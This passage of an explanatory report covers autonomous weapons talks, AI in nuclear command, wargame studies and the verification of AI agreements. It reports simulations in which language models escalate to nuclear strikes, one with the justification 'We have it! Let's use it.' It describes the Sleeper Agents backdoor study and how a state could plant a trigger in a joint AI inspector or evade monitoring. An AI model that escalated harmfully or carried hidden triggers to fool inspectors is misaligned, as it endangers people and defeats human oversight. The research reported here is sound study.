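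These resolutions aren't binding, so a government gives up little by voting for one. The October resolution called for negotiations, and the convention's review conference in Geneva the following month was the chance to begin them.

### What happened in Geneva

The conference could build on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that an expert group representing the convention's 128 parties had agreed on in September, as Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners accused the United States and Russia of weakening the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press. The Red Cross wanted a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. The United States proposed a five-year process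 leading to a non-binding text.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, 16 November, by objecting to observers taking part, including the European Union and campaign groups. It accused the EU of behaving irresponsibly, Infobae reports. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Much of the week's discussion took place in private because of the dispute.

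*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained a promise to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

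The conference gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Løvold, whose employer funds work in favour of a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats cited by Antena 3 said that Russia had acted in bad faith while American delegates had sought a compromise. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that one diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. It also quotes Brazil's ambassador, who says that "nobody's innocent" and suggests that other countries were behind Russia.

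These accounts are compatible if Russia did most of the blocking and the United States also wanted a weak result. It had voted against the October resolution, so it could help write a compromise without giving up anything it cared about. It could also let Russia take most of the blame.

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. The American objection appears to be broader. When the United States voted in 2025 against a related resolution on military AI, it warned of a move towards global governance, according to a quotation in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. The United States said, however,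 that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week.

All of these governments can truthfully say they are working on rules for autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, none of them has to change its weapons or cancel orders for new ones, and any of them can veto a binding text in 2028. The talks may still be useful, because agreed definitions would save time if an accident or a massacre made governments want limits quickly.

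### A treaty without the military powers

Supporters of binding rules could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could also work through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The assembly took a small step in that direction by setting up informal talks in New York in 2025, which Klare describes in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

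Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel probably wouldn't. It could still discourage other countries from buying the weapons and make it harder for manufacturers to sell them. The landmine treaty did much of this, even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Autonomous weapons would be harder to police than landmines, because a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing anything an inspector could see from outside.

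Members may also leave a treaty when they feel threatened by a country that never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began withdrawing from the landmine treaty because Russia had invaded Ukraine and they wanted to be able to mine their own borders.

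## Faster escalation in crises and nuclear command

A clash between autonomous weapons could be over before any national leader had heard of it, and leaders on both sides would then have to decide how to respond. The danger is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows although neither side intended it. Time to think is one of the main protections against this. When President John F. Kennedy learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, he and many of his advisers at first leaned towards bombing them. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead.

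### From the warning to the order

A nuclear attack would allow much less time. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might need only 10 to 15. The table divides the 30-minute flight among the steps a government would take to launch its own missiles before the enemy's landed. The times for each step are illustrative because the real procedures are secret and would vary.

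| Step | Minutes | How AI could save time | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2 | picks out a launch in satellite and radar data | mistakes something unfamiliar for a missile |
| Interpretation | 4 | compares sensors with intelligence reports | an enemy plants false data |
| Advice | 4 | drafts options and forecasts the enemy's response | makes a risky option look like the obvious one |
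| Decision | 10 | very little | the leader approves a plan without time to question it |
| Order and launch | 10 | checks and routes the order | hackers block or forge the order |

If AI halved the time needed for warning, interpretation and advice, the leader would have 15 minutes to decide instead of 10. Officials could use the extra five minutes to consult another radar station or telephone the other side. But the rival might use AI to make its attack faster or harder to detect, which would take that time away.

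Even the faster procedure would be too slow against a submarine's missile that arrives in 12 minutes, since it takes 15 minutes, not counting the time needed to decide. The leader would have to rely on weapons that could survive the attack. A government confident that it has such weapons can wait for confirmation, so it has less reason to automate anything.

AI also gives enemies a new target for deception. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate leading AI systems, and warn that third parties could also spread convincing deceptions. For example, a terrorist group might forge a recording of one president ordering an attack and send it to a rival president. Officials would also be reading large amounts of AI-generated material under pressure, and could come to rely on the system's judgement without understanding its limits.

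### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

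Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew that the warning system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite warning. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war.

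Petrov's doubt was useful because it drew on knowledge from outside the satellite system. A program trained only to recognise launches in satellite images could have made the same mistake as the satellites, but faster. A modern AI with Petrov's wider knowledge might have reached his conclusion, and might even have checked the angle of the sun. But the system's designers hadn't prepared it for the reflected sunlight that caused the false alarm, and the cause of the next false alarm may also be missing from an AI's training data.

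Most warnings of a missile attack are false because real attacks are so rare, and the same is true of alarms about a rival's AI project. An attack is more likely in a crisis, so an officer has far better reason to believe an alarm, which makes a false one more dangerous. Suppose a system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in 100,000, only about 1% of its alarms are real. If relations are so bad that the chance is one in 100, about 91% of alarms from the same equipment are real.

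Even if an AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about ten out of eleven alarms in ordinary times would still be false. Officers would also have less practice at dismissing false alarms, and they might trust an alarm more because the system had raised none for years.

### Language models in charge of states

Language models, which answer questions in ordinary text, could most easily enter this process as advisers. Researchers have tested how they handle a crisis by having them play the role of governments.

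Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated games in which copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose among 27 actions, from trade deals to a nuclear attack. They tested five models in three opening scenarios and ran ten games for each combination, 150 in all. They scored each action for escalation: −2 for a peaceful step, 0 for a routine one, 4 for military posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for a nuclear strike.

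No model's average escalation score fell significantly during the games, and some scores jumped by more than half in a single turn. GPT-3.5's average rose from about 10 to 26 in the scenario without an initial conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally did. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual safety training, launched about 20 nuclear strikes per game, and one of its justifications was "We have it! Let's use it."

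The average scores don't fully show this difference. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-4-Base, 20.9 against 19.1, although GPT-4-Base launched 17 times as many nuclear strikes. GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions overall, and many mild escalations can add up to the same score as a few catastrophic ones. Rivera and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, with simplified countries and actions that take effect immediately.

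Those models are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value from −95 to 1,000, which the models couldn't see. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

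The models used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike, meaning one against the enemy's homeland, in 76%. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of the highest escalation level it reached in each game rose from 175, a nuclear show of force, to 900, which is above a threat to strike the enemy's homeland. A test without a deadline would have made the model look much safer than it was.

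All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum. Under this rule, each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of going further than intended, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident. If the chance is 10% per action, the chance of at least one accident in ten actions is 65%. A long exchange of threats is therefore dangerous even if both sides mean to stop short of war.

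The rules of Payne's games probably explain part of the escalation. A side lost territory on every turn in which it escalated less than its opponent. Nuclear combat destroyed both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect who won. Some scenarios also included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings with confidence.

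### Are the models behaving like people?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and language models responded to the same crisis scenario. The 214 human participants had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds. They formed 48 teams and advised an American president on a confrontation with Chinese boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams, with 80 games for each version of the test.

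Lamparth and colleagues compared how often experts and AI models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o let a new AI weapon pick targets automatically more often than the experts did. But all three models were also more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so it is hard to call them simply more aggressive.

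In the simulated discussions, the advisers hardly ever disagreed, and describing them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the result. A leader who used a model in place of a room of advisers could therefore miss the objections that make a meeting worthwhile. However, the game had only two moves. The choices in the first didn't affect the second, and neither offered a nuclear option.

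Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to using games between models as evidence about human crises. They argue that wargames are valuable because they record how people reason under pressure, whereas games between models show only how models behave. They suggest that the models escalate because of the text they learn from. Published work on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats and resolve, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and officials' private doubts rarely appear in print.

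If this explanation is right, more writing about how to end a war or accept defeat might make later models more restrained, but nobody has shown that it would. Human games are also an imperfect standard. According to another article in War on the Rocks, they give players a "strong bias toward action" that doesn't match reality.

### The same model in different tests

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that the design of a test strongly affects its result. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) had eight models choose from fixed options in 151 situations written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. With variations and five repetitions, the models gave about 380,000 answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single move in a game against a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate.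 Both studies tested GPT-5.2, as did Payne's.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | long contest between two nuclear powers | in 64% of its games |
| Touchent | last move against a defenceless opponent | in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | separate questions with no later turns | in under 2% of answers about escalation |

Part of the gap arises because one study counts games and another counts single answers. If each decision were independent, a model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions would have a 33% chance of using them at least once in a crisis with 20 decisions. The rules matter too. In Touchent's game, a nuclear strike guaranteed victory at no risk, and the instructions described the country's leaders as expecting to win.

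Jensen and colleagues also found that models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the prompts about escalation. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a milder option in others. An official who asked once might receive a recommendation that the same model would contradict if asked again. Asking several times would easily reveal the inconsistency, but it wouldn't show which answer was best. Gemini was the most consistent model, and it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

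Details that seem minor, such as which country a model advises or which language it works in, could greatly affect how often it escalates. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy. In one version of the game in Touchent's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning but still launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. The rate rose to 93% when an English prompt explicitly told it to do all its analysis in English, but was 37% when the same prompt told it to do the analysis in Japanese.

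Rival governments would probably use different models, prompts and languages, so each could test its own AI adviser thoroughly and still be surprised by the other's. Jensen and colleagues found that models nearly always avoid nuclear use but choose nuclear threats in 8–22% of answers, depending on the model. If two governments followed advice to make nuclear threats in the same crisis, each might take the other's threat as a sign that war was close.

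### Could AI make leaders calmer?

AI might also correct human mistakes, as Sarah Kreps hopes. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2016 article by Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne for the same view. A program doesn't get tired in the second week of a crisis or panic when an alarm sounds. It could also compare thousands of reports and show that a rival's troop movements match last year's exercise.

Payne's games offer some support. In one, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, it identified a dangerous spiral but still chose a large nuclear campaign. The models also misjudged one another. Gemini once predicted that GPT-5.2 would attack only with conventional weapons, because GPT-5.2 had often bluffed, but GPT-5.2 chose widespread nuclear strikes that turn. Describing a misperception correctly didn't reliably lead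 to restraint or a better forecast.

Payne himself argued, in earlier work that Rendall and colleagues cite, that AI is poorly suited to judgements that need empathy and an understanding of context. In his view, a machine that assumed its opponents were purely rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Today's language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, which may help them understand context but can also give them human biases.

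None of these experiments tests the optimists' main claim that people would decide better with AI's help. Lamparth and colleagues had people and models play separately, and Jensen and colleagues list studying them together as future research. A good trial would give experienced teams the same crisis with and without an AI adviser, and include false alarms and forged messages. The optimistic case would be much stronger if the teams with AI rejected more of the false warnings without missing real attacks. The benefit would also have to hold when the opposing team had its own AI adviser.

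Early-warning staff could evaluate an AI system by running it alongside their existing systems for several years, without acting on its conclusions, and counting its false alarms and the test launches it missed. The record would include no real attacks, so the trial would provide better evidence about false alarms than about how the system would perform in a war.

### The Soviet "dead hand"

Handing part of the launch process to machines has a precedent. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, better known as the "dead hand", in case an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, the leaders had to switch it on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

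This arrangement left the last step to people, although the crew would have had little information and nobody to consult. It may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who trusted it had less need to fire before an apparent attack landed. A system that acted without the crew would equally reassure a government that feared a sudden strike, but it would remove the last chance for a person to question the sensor data.

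Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A leader who expects to have no time to order a response may prefer an automatic one to none. Payne mentions experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats can be more believable because people have less control over them. Having less control also makes an accident harder to stop.

### Promises to keep people in control

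In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They refer to an overview of these pledges that the Arms Control Association published in July 2026.

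Government promises about human control of nuclear weapons vary in scope. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed to keeping people involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 US statement with China covers only the decision. Under that narrower wording, AI could detect an apparent attack, judge it to be real, select targets and recommend a response, as long as a person approved the launch, even if that leader had one minute to decide and no independent information.

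In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, calling on nuclear-armed states to maintain human control and oversight. The United States and Russia voted against it, even though both say that people will control their nuclear weapons. A government can accept the principle of human control but refuse to let other countries define how its command system should work.

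These pledges are very hard to check. An inspector could see an officer at a console but not whether the officer had the time and information to reject the computer's advice. As with drones, engineers could change the software after the inspector left. A full inspection would have to examine the command network itself, and no nuclear power wants to show a rival where that network is weakest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi added no formal commitment. American officials had, however, announced plans for a line to report AI incidents.

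Governments have selfish reasons to keep the promise, since few leaders want software to be able to start a nuclear war without them. The pressure to break it comes mainly from leaders' fear of losing their weapons, or their lives, before they can respond. A government could reduce that pressure, even if it didn't trust its rival, by planning to retaliate only after an attack had landed. Its leader would then have hours to decide instead of ten minutes, provided enough weapons and a working chain of command survived.

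## Checking that a rival keeps an agreement

A government can promise to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, or to stop its companies from training more powerful models, but its rivals need a way to check that it has kept the promise. Verification matters most in a trust dilemma, where each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Roussel and colleagues say a lack of verification methods could defeat a pause even if both states wanted one.

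### How soon cheating must come to light

Suppose two states agree to stop some kind of AI research, and one of them continues in secret. It gains *g* in each period until its rival finds out, after *L* periods. The agreement then ends, and the cheater loses *d* in every later period. The number *L* is the detection lag. A discount factor δ measures patience: a gain in the next period is worth δ times the same gain now. The cheater's gains add up to *g*(1 − δᴸ) ÷ (1 − δ) and its later losses to *d*δᴸ ÷ (1 − δ), so honesty pays if

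*g*(1 − δᴸ) ≤ *d*δᴸ.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and *g* and *d* are both 1. With a lag of six periods, the left side is 0.47 and the right side is 0.53, so the agreement holds. With a lag of seven, the figures are 0.52 and 0.48, so cheating is the better choice. If the gain from cheating doubles, the longest lag at which the agreement holds falls to three periods.

Fast AI progress has a similar effect, because each secret advance can help produce the next. If the cheater's gain starts at 1 but grows by 50% per period, the longest safe lag again falls from six periods to three. The cheater might also get so far ahead that it no longer minds losing the agreement, in which case *d* is close to zero and almost any lag is too long.

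*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that rivals who are nearly equal have less time to respond to a secret advance, so their agreements need more monitoring and end sooner. In its main example, a follower six months behind would need about a year to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. A follower with more computing power would catch up faster by doing its own research.

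Real inspectors can't promise to find a violation by a certain date. If their chance of finding it is the same in every period, that chance must be at least 11% for the agreement in the original example to hold. One method with a 5% chance per period would be too weak, but three independent methods with 5% each would have a combined chance of 14%. Several weak checks can therefore support an agreement, as long as a cheater can't evade them all with the same trick.

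The model leaves out false alarms. A state that mistook an honest rival for a cheater would end a good agreement needlessly. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by a co-author of a plan for an AI slowdown, rates the deal collapsing as a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret project.

### Finding the chips

Most verification proposals start with AI chips, since a state can hide an algorithm more easily than a warehouse full of hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight such proposals and conclude that inspectors could probably track new chips and control the ones they know about, but would struggle to find existing chips that somebody had hidden.

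New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, three firms supply their high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), count fewer than 20 factories for inspectors to watch. A registry could then record each chip's owner and location through every sale. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to check that owners take obsolete chips out of use.

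Millions of chips went on sale before any such registry existed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

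Satellites can find large data centres more easily than small ones. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and usually needs cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones.

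Electricity records have the same limit. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to investigate one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is too many. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say a determined state might conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could put such a site on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal it.

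The strictest of the eight proposals, from researchers at MIRI, would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. A group that size is more than 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find, so the proposal would depend almost entirely on tracking chips from the factory.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can visit it, count the chips and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says such visits are possible today but take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A visit also doesn't reveal what the chips are computing.

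Developers could keep records of every training run and let inspectors repeat random parts of them. If a developer divided a year's work into 10,000 pieces and falsified 5% of them, inspectors who repeated 60 pieces would have a 95% chance of picking at least one falsified piece. They would redo less than 1% of the computing.

The developer won't want to hand over its data and code, though. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a way around this:

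1. While the developer's chips work, trusted hardware produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data. The code reveals nothing about the data, but nobody can later swap the data without the code failing to match.
2. The developer brings the data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes and test whether the work followed the rules.
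4. Only the result leaves the building.

The trusted hardware in the first step could be part of the AI chip or a separate device. Some chips already have security features that could produce the codes, but Harack and colleagues see serious problems with adding new ones. An outsider can't check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could never be sure that the chip had no hidden functions. Separate devices can be much simpler, and both sides could build them together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes through a data centre's connection to the outside world. Inspectors could test a developer's records against this evidence, but it wouldn't help them find an undeclared data centre.

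A cruder method limits how fast data can move between groups of chips, without inspecting the data. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are only text and take up very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The owner could still serve customers but could hardly train a large model.

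### People who might talk

A secret project needs staff, and any of them might report it. If each person who knows about the project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 people has a 99% chance of exposure that year, and one with 50 has a 39% chance. If fear or loyalty cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the project with 500 people has only a 39% chance of exposure.

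*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the value of whistleblower programmes as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart propose offering whistleblowers asylum and having inspectors interview staff on neutral ground. Spies can look for violations without the rival's permission, but a government may be unable to share their evidence without exposing the spies.

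Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The last three could start soonest. The technical layers could be more precise, but a capable state could probably get around them until engineers solve many problems. The table combines this assessment with those of Scher and Thiergart and of Harack and colleagues.

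| Method | How soon it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and spying | now | small sites; evidence that is hard to share |
| On-site inspection | now, with permission | not continuous; may expose secrets |
| Registry of chips | within a year | chips sold before it began |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | within a year | loyal or frightened staff |
| Separate devices beside the chips | several months to two years to develop, then about a year to install | no testing yet against a determined state |
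| Repeating recorded work | once both sides have a data centre they trust | says little about work left out of the records |
| New features inside chips | at least two years, then more than a year to replace old chips | possible hidden functions |

These periods count from the start of a serious effort, not from the reports' publication. Harack wrote in *AI Verification* (April 2026) that a complete system would still take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. If rivals didn't start work until a crisis began, they would have only the first four methods for most of it.

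### What inspectors could miss

Better algorithms are the hardest thing to detect, because a researcher can carry one in her head. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. Together, these trends would mean that a project that needs 100 MW today would need only about 4 MW in two years, which is too little for satellites to find reliably. An agreement that also limited research might slow this progress, but inspectors would find such a limit even harder to check.

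A cheater can also split one large project among many small sites. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each do the work of one with 100,000. Each would use about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30%, a government could easily afford it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* acknowledges that a state could hide thousands of chips in groups below the reporting limit and deny everything if somebody found a group. MIRI's draft agreement therefore limits connections between unmonitored chips to 25 gigabits per second, which makes this kind of training harder. Inspectors still need to find the connections.

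A rival could also hide work in known data centres. If sensors could account for a site's work only to within 5%, it could hide the equivalent of 5,000 chips working full time in a data centre with 100,000 chips, or 50,000 across ten such data centres. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly because errors of this kind could conceal smaller ones.

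Small projects can still be dangerous, because a laboratory that already has a powerful model can run a few copies of it on very little hardware. An agreement that only limits training therefore wouldn't stop a government from using an existing model to plan cyberattacks. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising answer is to keep every copy in a few closely guarded data centres. That isn't possible for open-weight models, which anyone may already have downloaded.

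Military use is especially hard to check, since an army can use the same model as a bank. Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable, but would allow only limited verification of rules for AI-enabled weapons. Weapons move around, and an inspection detailed enough to show how one works would also help an enemy defeat it.

### How nuclear inspection compares

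The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, also faces a detection lag. It aims to discover within about a month whether a state has diverted bomb-ready plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because a state could turn such material into a weapon within weeks. To do this, the agency keeps accounts of nuclear material, visits sites, watches them with cameras, analyses dust and studies satellite images. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods for verifying AI agreements, drawing on experience with nuclear and other weapons.

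An AI agreement would be harder to check than a nuclear one in some ways and easier in others. Inspectors can detect from dust that a building once held enriched uranium, but chips leave no comparable trace of a past training run. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability also falls by two-thirds a year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. But advanced chips come from a handful of factories, whereas uranium occurs in many countries, and a hidden stock of chips becomes obsolete.

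Rival states have monitored each other's factories before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant for years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles helped make that treaty possible.

### AI as an inspector

AI could do some of this checking. Clymer's satellite software already does, although so far it is useful only for large sites. A more capable system could compare satellite images with electricity records, building permits and shipping data, and give human analysts a short list of places to investigate.

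AI might also inspect secrets that no rival would show to a human. Ordinary programs can already do a simple version of this. Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Each participant could trust the result without seeing the others' data. The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a feature of some chips that keeps data secret even while a program is using it. Harack thinks this protection is good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it against a serious attack by the United States or China.

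Scher and Thiergart propose that two states jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI that could study a model in detail, run experiments on it and report only a short conclusion. Limiting the report would protect secrets well, because a thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 125 bytes, while the weights of a large model take up hundreds of billions of bytes. They estimated in 2024 that such systems were one to four years away, if AI became competent and trustworthy enough.

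### AI as a negotiator and guarantor

The evidence for AI as a negotiator comes from much easier settings than arms control. In a Google DeepMind experiment, published in *Science* in 2024, small groups of people in Britain discussed divisive political questions, and an AI drafted statements that each group might accept. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The participants had no weapons or state secrets to protect, and nothing they agreed to was binding. Two governments might still use a similar system to search thousands of possible deals for one that both prefer to no deal. The system would work better if both governments told it truthfully which terms they would accept, but a government would do so only if it was sure that its rival couldn't read the answer.

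AI could also help states make promises that they can't secretly break, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). For example, two states could have an AI monitor both sides' data centres and alert both governments at once if either broke the rules. Some proposals would add chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence from an international authority. A state could still seize a data centre and expel the inspectors, but everyone would know immediately. In the model, such a system cuts *L* almost to zero but doesn't raise *d*, so other states would still need to be able and willing to respond.

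No government has entrusted an arms control agreement to an AI in this way. Scher and Thiergart also discuss training each country's models to refuse to help break a treaty. They estimate that this would take 1 to 100 years, and they put a question mark after the estimate.

### Who would trust the inspecting system?

One advantage of using code instead of human inspectors, according to Harack, is that both sides can examine every byte and confirm that the code can't remember or transmit more than it should. This check works for a simple program but not for a large AI model, because nobody can yet read a model's intentions from its billions of weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A state that helped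 to train a joint AI inspector might hide a similar trigger that made the inspector overlook that state's violations.

Each state could instead bring its own AI to the neutral data centre. The host would then have to keep the visiting AI from smuggling secrets out in its report, which a simple program could do by allowing only "pass", "fail" or "unclear". But a biased AI could still report "fail" for an honest rival. People from both sides would have to settle such disputes, and they might need to see some of the secrets the system was meant to protect.

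More capable AI would also help cheaters. Scher and Thiergart note that security experts plan for attacks by about 1,000 skilled people with a budget of up to $1 billion. Few states can mount such an attack today. With AI as capable as human experts, an attack might involve the equivalent of 100,000 such people. Programmers could update an inspecting AI to counter this, but replacing the chips and devices that it relied on for evidence would take much longer. A superintelligent system might find a new way to make advanced chips outside the factories that inspectors were watching. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design verification now for a world with such systems.

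## What governments have agreed so far

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They had not agreed to inspect each other's data centres or to limit what their companies build.

### The incidents

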